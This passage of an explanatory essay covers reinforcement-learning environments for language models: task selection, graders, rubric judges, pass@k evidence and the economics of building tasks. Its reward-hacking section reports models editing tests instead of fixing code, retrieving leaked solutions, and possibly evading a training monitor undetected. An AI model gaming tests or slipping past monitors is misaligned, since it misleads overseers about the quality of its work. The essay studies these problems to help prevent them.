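*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that filtering trains the model more to avoid mistakes it has seen than to repeat its rare successes. A correct answer to a hard problem nearly always belongs to a group with mixed results, so filtering barely changes the average advantage of correct answers. Many wrong answers belong to groups in which every answer failed, and removing those groups makes the average penalty for a wrong answer larger. It isn't clear that this larger average should matter much, because the discarded groups had no effect on the weights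 anyway, and the positive and negative advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero.

### Choosing tasks by regret

A pass rate can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is merely too hard for now, since the model scores zero on both. Regret can. *TRACED* (2025) defines it as

regret = best achievable score − the model's score.

A task has no regret if it is impossible, because even a perfect player would fail it, or if the model has already mastered it. Regret is highest when success is possible but the model keeps failing.

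No one knows the best achievable score on most tasks, so *SPADE* (2026) estimates it by letting the model try a task with and without a short hint. The hint raised the average score from 0 to 1 on one task and from 0.30 to 0.65 on another. The first task had the larger gap, or regret, so it would get higher priority. If the model fails even with the hint, the method treats the task as too hard. The method depends on good hints. A useless hint makes a solvable task look impossible, and a hint that gives away the answer can make a task look like a good next step when it isn't.

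A simpler option is to choose tasks that the model solves some of the time, an approach that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls learnability. One way to score a task is p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate, which is highest when p is 50%. This score needs no hints or estimates of perfect play, but it gives low priority to tasks that the model is only beginning to solve.

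### The grader decides what counts as success

The prompt for our sales program might include only the fact that the program crashes on empty files. A fixed version could report a total of zero, print a warning or skip the file. The hidden tests determine which of these the model will learn, so they are part of the specification even though the model never sees them.

Graders can mistakenly accept bad work or reject good work. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the instructions, and others that required the model to reproduce a typo in the original program. A careful engineer's solution would fail such a test, so training would push the model away from that solution.

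Ye and colleagues tried to keep tests consistent with the written instructions by having an agent check every test against them. For example, if the instructions require a certain type of error, the test checks the type but not the wording of the message. They also had a reviewing agent examine sample solutions and reject tasks whose tests wrongly passed or failed those solutions. Mismatches can still be hard to find. An AI reviewer built by the Qwen Team was better at detecting unclear instructions than at detecting tests that didn't match the instructions.

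A builder also has to decide what to leave out of the score. AI Engineer's *RL Environments at Scale* (2025), an account of a talk by Will Brown, describes an environment in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The grader scores the answer and records the number of searches, but gives that number zero weight. On the same tasks, a small penalty for each search could train the model to rely more on its memory, while a small bonus could train it to search unnecessarily.

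### Reward hacking

A grader that accepts bad work can teach a model to produce it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes an early robotics experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking.

Coding tasks allow many similar shortcuts. A model could make our sales program return zero for the exact file used in a test but still crash on other empty files, or it could delete the failing check. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests instead of fixing the code. Anthropic reduced the problem in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making the rewards clearer and monitoring the model's behaviour. *FrogNano* (2026) lists related tricks, such as narrow fixes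 for special cases and changes to the settings that determine which tests run.

GRPO uses only the score, so it rewards these tricks as much as an honest repair. If 1 rollout in a group of 64 fixes the bug and 3 pass by cheating, three quarters of the positive weight goes to the cheating. This gives builders another reason to avoid tasks that are far too hard, since a shortcut may be the only thing that works often enough for the model to learn it.

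Hiding the tests until the rollout is over prevents the simplest cheating. Builders also have to remove copies of the answer. A repository's history may contain the later commit that fixed the bug, and a compiled file may preserve a feature they deleted from the source code. Ye and colleagues had an agent search each environment for such leaks before training, and rejected the task if a leak made it possible to skip the work.

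Some shortcuts appear only once the model is good enough to find them. The Qwen Team had removed later commits and switched off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still retrieved material containing a solution in 4.3% of rollouts. Those rollouts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The team then added a monitor that examined the model's commands, edits and network use, and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three sets of coding problems:

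| Average share of rollouts | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model solved 50% more problems without suspicious behaviour, but its total pass rate fell. A laboratory that looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the monitor used in training was also used to classify rollouts as suspicious. If the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor couldn't detect, those rollouts would count as honest, so the true rate of cheating may be higher than 0.6%.

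The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed grader will keep working as models improve. That fits what builders told Barber and Denain, which was that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment and took many rounds of revision to achieve. Environments therefore also need maintenance, because a stronger model may learn to cheat on a task that gave accurate rewards last year.

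### Grading without tests

Much useful work, such as writing a clear report or designing a good-looking web page, has no test that a program can run. For this work, builders can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have another model judge whether a response meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights are positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones.

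For an explanation of a tax rule, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the correct threshold and 3 for a worked example, and subtract 4 for an invented source. The score is the total divided by the 8 points available, so a response with the correct threshold but no worked example scores 0.625, and an invented source lowers that to 0.125. The rubric breaks a vague request for a good explanation into smaller judgements and weights each by its importance.

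Experts can contribute to an environment by helping to write its rubric. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write criteria, according to Patel and AJ. The model that applies the rubric also matters. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and skipping responses on which the judges disagreed worked better.

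*Autorubric* (2026) shows that the benefit can run out quickly. In a small experiment with 402 prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training set to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On separate prompts, perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. A check with a different judge also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive, so some of the gain may reflect the first judge's preferences.

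For web pages, the Qwen Team used checklists averaging about 26 items. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. But when comparing two individual pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of this low agreement, but it is still a concern for training because GRPO depends on comparing individual attempts at the same task, not on ranking whole models.

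Those judges saw only source code and screenshots, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that operates the page. One model plans clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a browser, and a second model scores the recording. Training with this judge gave better results without the growth in length, and extra code no longer helped unless it changed what happened on the page.

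Model judges can investigate other kinds of work in a similar way. *DUET* (2026) includes instructions for a spreadsheet grader that must work out what a correct result would contain before it looks at the model's workbook. The grader then compares the edited workbook with the original cell by cell, and must not rely on the model's own summary. This method checks more than a fixed list of cells would, but the grader can make mistakes when it works out the correct result.

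The person who requested the work is in some ways the best judge of it. The Qwen Team collected conversations between its company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label how the engineers responded at each turn. After the opening requests, 20.0% of responses were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually move on to the next request without comment. The labels also record whether a complaint was fair, because users sometimes reject work that did what they had asked.

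## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning can build skill from scratch, as it did with AlphaZero in chess. But a language model has usually trained on trillions of tokens before reinforcement learning begins, and it may already be able to do what the grader rewards, at least occasionally. If environments only make such skills reliable, most of the specification lies in the pretraining data. If they also teach skills that the data didn't supply, building more environments can extend what a model can do. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry little information, but that doesn't settle the question, because a few bits can be enough to select a rare and valuable behaviour.

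### Many tries at the same problem

Researchers usually compare a trained model with its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, by giving both many tries at each problem. They report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model's pass rate on a problem is p and its tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

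In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Averaging over all the problems gives pass@k.

Suppose a test has 100 problems and training changes the pass rates like this:

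| Number of problems | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 50% | 90% |
| 30 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

Training doubles pass@1, the average pass rate, from 20.8% to 42%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, falls from about 80% to 70%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 69 tries. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries, and the trained model no longer solves ten problems of this kind.

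### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or visual problems. The trained models did better on the first try, but the starting versions caught up and then overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained counterpart did. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell.

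Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' successes, but they can't explain most of the result. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to five of the six from AIME 2024. They found the same pattern in coding, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

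Training may make a model stop solving hard problems it could once solve because updates from easier problems change the same weights it uses for the hard ones. The main experiments used 8 rollouts per problem. At a pass rate of 2%, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem while it keeps learning from easier ones. Using 32 rollouts helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. Raising the randomness of the trained model's answers didn't close the gap either.

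Yue and colleagues also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was higher than its base model's at every k they tried. The teacher's answers had supplied something the base model lacked, whereas reinforcement learning seemed only to bring out abilities the base model already had. It did not bring them out fully, since with each of the six training algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

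*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 tries at each. But its average pass rate on them was already 23.5%, so they weren't especially hard for it. The paper attributes most of the improvement from short training runs to better formatting, and finds a modest gain in reasoning from longer runs.

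### When reliability amounts to a new ability

A correct solution that turns up once in 256 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Yue and colleagues accept this, since they use pass@k to measure a model's potential, not its practical value. Reliability matters even more for an agent, because it can change which tasks the agent is able to complete.

Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is 0.02%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at single steps it could already do, but the model can now complete the whole task, which the base model couldn't do in practice.

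Reinforcement learning algorithms have nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct answer, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. But a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so no answer is strictly impossible. This weakens the argument that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. The limit depends on whether correct answers appear within the number of rollouts that a laboratory can run. The limit can also move during training, because a model that has learned to do ten steps reliably will reach the eleventh more often.

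### Combining skills

To test whether training can produce a new combination of skills, researchers need to know exactly what a model could do beforehand. To make this possible, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the grader accepted an answer only if every intermediate string was correct.

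Qu taught small models F and G separately by supervised fine-tuning, then gave some of them examples that combined the two. All the models went through the same reinforcement learning. These are some of the results on 150 new problems:

| Model | Combined examples beforehand | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
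| Gemma-3-1B | none | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

All these models could do F or G alone almost perfectly. Without examples that combined the two, Qwen never combined them, and reinforcement learning didn't help. Gemma also failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems before reinforcement learning, but solved nearly half the problems afterwards. Qu found in the records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

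With 100 combined examples, Qwen's pass@64 rose along with its pass@1, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. With 300, the model could already solve most of the problems, and the larger gain was in pass@1. So the same training method can add a combination of skills to one model and mainly make another more reliable. Qu's tasks are artificial and the models tiny, but the results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

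Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which long training runs, or tasks designed to require new combinations, produced behaviour that extensive sampling from the base model didn't reveal. According to Qu, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could raise pass@k at large k when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but tended to narrow the model's range of answers if supervised fine-tuning came first. Supervised fine-tuning can't fully explain the narrowing, though, because Yue and colleagues' main mathematics models skipped that stage.

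More detailed graders can help when successes are rare. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. The pass rate reached 10.2% with a pass-or-fail grader and 92.2% with a grader that gave partial credit for five parts of the solution.

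Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's pass@k. It doesn't quite show that, because a model with a 3.9% pass rate has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 128 tries. In a harder test, they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer until it stopped giving it entirely. With the detailed grader, the model then learned to earn partial credit but still never reached the correct answer. The grader also had to contain the main parts of the solution, so some of what the model learned came from the person who had solved the problem.

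### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing skills, a model might improve even when its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced a gain almost three quarters as large.

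*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models, unlike Qwen models, improved little or got worse under random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

*Spurious Rewards* summarizes the original paper's explanation as a bias in GRPO's clipping rule. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token that starts at 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping limits only its decreases. For a token that starts at 1%, clipping limits changes in both directions. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the clipping lets likely tokens gain on balance. This strengthens the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to have suited these problems. A model with less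 useful habits would gain nothing from the same bias.

Memorization is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards cause the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the original experiment and found that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the prompt template. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one.

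*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorization account. Its training problems came from a collection that, as far as the researchers could tell, Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. That rules out memorized training problems but not memorized test problems. The paper also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, researchers trained an early version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens, with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem that wasn't there, and rewarded its answers at random. The model's accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Leaving out the instruction gave a very different result, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Random tokens can't teach mathematics, so the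 training must have brought out something the models had already learned.

Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under random rewards when they trained it on 100 mathematics problems. With 10,000 varied conversations instead, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Random rewards on the same 100 problems cut a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. That model was already good at these problems and had little ability left to bring out, which may be why it fared so differently from the early OLMo 2 model.

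Researchers still disagree about how reinforcement learning improves models, but as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues, a better score after it doesn't show that the model has gained a new capability. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the grader, and a test newer than the model would reduce the risk that the model had memorized the answers.

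### From one environment to another

Environments would be a much more powerful part of the specification if practice in one improved a model's performance in others. An engineer could then build a few hundred and expect the model to improve on thousands of tasks that none of them covered. OpenAI's early game-playing agents didn't generalize this way, but they lacked the broad knowledge that pretraining provides.

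Zeng and colleagues tried to provide such breadth by hand in RLVE, a 2025 project with 400 environments that have automatic graders and adapt their difficulty to the model. A sorting puzzle, for example, could use longer lists as the model improves. *SPADE* cites RLVE among studies showing that training on many gradable environments improves generalization. It also notes that people can expand a fixed collection only as fast as they can write new environments, and reports better results on held-out benchmarks from environments that a model designed for itself.

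The best evidence on how many environments are needed comes from Agent-World, a 2026 project that trained models to use software tools. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) reports that the models' average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Another project, Agent World Model, also found diminishing returns.

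Part of the early rise probably comes from basic practice with the tools more than from variety. A model trained in no environments has had no such practice, and even one environment could teach it to write commands in the right format. To isolate the value of variety, researchers would have to divide the same total number of rollouts among different numbers of environments. According to Li and colleagues, the field has yet to establish scaling laws for environments or the link between environments and capabilities.

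Results on new tasks can also differ greatly from results on tasks like those in training. In Endless Terminals, another project that Jiaxin Zhang describes, a model improved strongly on generated command-line tasks but gained little on a human-written benchmark. Its skills transferred much better when supervised fine-tuning had first taught it how to work in that setting. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found a possible reason for poor transfer. On two combinatorial problems, training improved the scores, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb, which may not work on other problems.

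Reinforcement learning on mathematics may improve a particularly narrow set of abilities. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. This is one person's impression, and someone who sells more elaborate environments has a commercial reason to hold it. The claim is still plausible, since a typical mathematics problem gives a model no practice at reading error messages or keeping track of files. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that the benefits of reinforcement learning didn't spread far. Performance on general benchmarks stayed largely unchanged after reinforcement learning and got worse after supervised fine-tuning.

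Another researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in a collection should resemble each other and draw on the same skills. Qu's results fit this advice, because reinforcement learning worked best on models already trained on how the separate skills fit together. A collection of unrelated tasks might be more varied but give the model fewer chances to combine what it has learned.

### Small open models and frontier systems

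For small open models, the evidence suggests that text and worked examples supply most of the component skills, while reinforcement learning makes those skills reliable and can sometimes join them into something new. The two contributions often can't be separated. In Qu's experiment, Qwen stayed at 0% with reinforcement learning alone, reached 6.4% with 100 combined examples alone, and reached 45.2% with both, so most of the gain depended on using them together.

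It is much harder to say whether the same holds for frontier systems. Outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison on a commercial model unless the laboratory gives them access to the base version, and they don't know which environments the model was trained in or for how long. A frontier model has probably learned far more in pretraining than a 7-billion-parameter model, so reinforcement learning has more to bring out. Its reinforcement learning also runs for longer and includes tasks with many steps, which gives the model more opportunity to build new combinations. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

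Even with access to the base version, researchers might not be able to tell whether training had taught the model something new or made it reliable enough to finish a long task. On a task with dozens of steps, the base version's pass@256 could be close to zero even if it could do each step fairly well, so researchers would also have to test the steps separately.

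## Is environment building the bottleneck on AI progress?

The bottleneck on AI progress is the input that would speed progress most per extra dollar spent. An input can be necessary without being the bottleneck. A laboratory needs electricity to train models, but if it already has enough, buying more won't help. An input can also take up most of the budget and still be a poor place to spend the next dollar.

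Kevin Lu argued that reinforcement learning lacks an equivalent of the internet, and Barber and Denain, who cite him, call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck. The public evidence supports a narrower claim. Laboratories seem to be short of reliable graders, and of people who can vouch for those graders, for work that no program can check, such as legal advice or slide decks. For routine coding, computing power is probably the tighter limit.

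A simple model shows why the size of each budget doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the pace of progress is

P = A · E^a · C^b,

where E is the stock of good training tasks, C is computing power, A stands for everything else, and a and b measure how strongly progress responds to tasks and to computing. If prices are constant, one more dollar adds a·P/S_E when a laboratory spends it on tasks and b·P/S_C when it spends it on computing, where S_E and S_C are the amounts it already spends. Take a laboratory that spends $1 billion on tasks and $19 billion on computing. Even if progress responds ten times as strongly to computing, the next dollar achieves 1.9 times as much when it goes on tasks.

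A laboratory that knew a and b would move money until the two returns were equal, so a lasting bottleneck needs an explanation. There may be a supply that doesn't grow when buyers offer more money. Laboratories also might not know a and b, since there are no scaling laws for environments.

### Prices and suppliers

In January 2026, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though rare software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. A laboratory pays four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

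*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Even 900 copies would cost only $18 million at the usual price, and a laboratory can reuse them for later models, so most of the money is probably spent on tasks.

Later in the year, Brendan Foody, who runs the data supplier Mercor, gave a wider price range of $50 to $10,000 per task in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Mercor pays lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to write the tasks. One that takes ten hours of expert time at $150 an hour costs the company $1,500 before it adds a margin. Foody says that certain frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, the price he gives for legal tasks, that would come to $1.2 billion a year from one supplier. He has an interest in making demand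 sound strong, and many of those tasks may be cheaper.

The figure is at least in line with a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing, about $19 billion.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Half a year of the budget it had discussed for environments would be $500 million, or about 8% of that, though it may have spent more or less. Its total computing bill, which includes serving customers, has since risen to nearly $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by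 4x per year*.

More than 35 companies have started selling environments, and most have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from over a dozen suppliers and wants enough competition among them to push prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team to rely less on outside suppliers.

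American data companies also sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of services a year, although EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cautions that this figure covers far more than environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that suppliers try to sell each product to many customers quickly because it loses value as models improve. A laboratory therefore can't stock up on tasks once and stop buying.

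### How much computing a task uses

Mechanize, a company that builds and sells environments, argued in August 2025 that laboratories should pay far more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, based the case on the computing that each task uses during training. Their estimate works as follows:

1. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. A rollout on a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens, which would cost $1.50.
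2. A training run needs a group of rollouts on each task. With 64, the number used for DeepSeek-R1, the cost is $96.
3. A laboratory reuses its tasks in experiments and later training runs. Five uses bring the cost to $480.
4. Rollouts were getting about five times longer each year. A year later, the same task would use $2,400 of computing.

A laboratory has to pay for both the task and the computing. With $2,400 of computing, a task priced at $200 costs $2,600 in total, and one priced at $2,000 costs $4,400. The second task has ten times the price, but it is the better purchase if the model learns more than 1.7 times as much from it. If each task used $50 of computing, the model would have to learn more than 8.2 times as much.

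The arithmetic is sound, but Erdil and colleagues don't measure how much more models learn from an expensive task, and their company gains if laboratories believe the difference is large. Ye and colleagues found that training on screened tasks worked better than training on a larger unscreened set, which gives some independent support for paying attention to quality. But screening tasks is much cheaper than having engineers build each one by hand.

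Rollouts of half a million tokens are no longer hypothetical, since the training run that Ye and colleagues describe allowed slightly more. The cost of a token is harder to update in the estimate, because list prices include profit. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, estimates that Anthropic's margin on running its Fable models is probably above 80%, compared with 40% across the company in 2025. At an 80% margin, tokens that sell for $15 per million cost $3 to produce.

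Foody says Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks, or about $280 per task.

| Basis | Computing per task, one run | Computing per task, five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000-token rollouts at $15 per million (2025) | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000-token rollouts at $15 per million | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000-token rollouts at $3 per million | $96 | $480 |
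| Mercor's run on GLM 4.7 | about $280 | about $1,400 |

The token-based figures leave out the computing needed to update the weights. They also differ by a factor of five depending on whether computing is valued at its selling price or its production cost. The selling price is the better choice if the laboratory could have sold the computing to customers. Anthropic seems to be in this position, since its filing describes demand that exceeds its available computing. The production cost is the better choice for a laboratory with idle chips, where the $2,000 task would have to teach 3.6 times as much as the $200 one, so cheap tasks look considerably better.

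Mechanize also predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. This was partly right. Some legal tasks now sell for $2,000, but Mercor still prices others at $50.

### What a billion dollars buys

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates what a laboratory could spend on environments. He guesses that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in total in 2025, a twentieth of which would be well over $1 billion. He lists three ways to spend $1 billion on environments, and we can add the computing that the tasks would use over five training runs.

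| Price per task | Number of tasks | Computing at $480 per task | Computing at $2,400 per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 10 million | $4.8 billion | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $480 million | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $48 million | $240 million |

A $100 task pays for about an hour of a software engineer's time. A billion dollars would buy ten million of these tasks, and on the higher estimate, the computing to use them would cost more than OpenAI's entire projected 2026 budget for research computing. At $10,000 per task, the computing costs much less than the tasks. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars on tasks could therefore run short of computing if it buys the $100 kind, or short of tasks if it buys the $10,000 kind.

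Greenblatt estimates a lower compute cost, $10 to $1,000 per task, because he assumes that a long rollout costs between 10 cents and $1. He thinks the price of a task could reasonably be of the same order of magnitude as the cost of training on it. He also expects engineers to build similar tasks in batches, which would let them put a lot of work into each batch without making each task very expensive.

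All three collections are large by past standards. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Even at $10,000 per task, $1 billion would buy about four times as many. The leading laboratories could afford this, so a lasting shortage would have to come from something that money can't easily buy.

### Quality control

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is the main obstacle to growth. A founder also said that the company would earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required quality, and that nothing else was holding it back. This is direct evidence of a shortage, because customers wanted more good tasks than the company could deliver. According to a researcher at one of the newer laboratories, contractors may also be using language models to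 do their work, so someone has to check for that too.

Graders are particularly hard to get right. Foody says someone writing a rubric for a slide deck has to anticipate perhaps ten good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes. Mercor tests a rubric by scoring ten attempts from the model the rubric will help train. People and automated checks then review whether the scores match the purpose of the task. Models help with much of the work of writing rubrics, but in Foody's experience a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes. It might get half the criteria right, which he considers too noisy for training.

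Longer tasks cost more to check. Having a second expert solve a ten-hour task without seeing the answer adds $1,500 at $150 an hour. Some of Mercor's tasks would take a person up to a month. If we count a month as 160 hours, the same check would cost $24,000, more than twice the highest price Foody quotes. He expects laboratories to need tasks that would take a person 1,000 hours, which would cost $150,000 to check this way. Builders of very long tasks will usually need a cheaper check, which may miss errors that a full solution would reveal.

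Buyers also have trouble telling good products from bad ones. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese laboratories have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they knew those were good. Laboratories would have less reason to copy each other's choices if quality were easy to judge in advance.

These difficulties weaken the claim that environments in general are the bottleneck. If extra money mostly buys faulty tasks, spending more on environments achieves little. Spending more on better ways to check tasks might achieve much more, because it would increase the value of every task and of the computing used on it. Quality control is therefore a better candidate for the bottleneck than environment building as a whole.

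### Computing power and better learning

Computing power is another strong candidate for the bottleneck, because of its rising price rather than the total spent on it. Dwarkesh notes that short-term rental prices for chips have risen more than 40% since February 2026. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the short-term price. Laboratories are bidding up the price of computing, while the price of tasks hasn't risen as clearly. But much of the demand for chips comes from serving paying customers, so high prices don't prove that more computing would speed up research more than better tasks would.

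It is hard to tell from finished models how much progress came from environments and how much from computing power. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute 18 months of progress to post-training. But during that time OpenAI increased both its reinforcement-learning tasks and the computing power it used on them. The cause of a jump in the results of Anthropic's models in spring 2026 was equally unclear. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations, including a larger training run, general skill at acting as an agent, and more productive researchers.

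METR later examined Anthropic's development work from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to help from AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. If environments were a fixed limit, progress should not have sped up so much.

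There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of various bottlenecks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Graders for such tasks are the easiest to build, so progress on them could be rapid even if graders for other work were scarce. Anthropic's models may also have helped its staff build environments faster, which would have eased a shortage as it arose.

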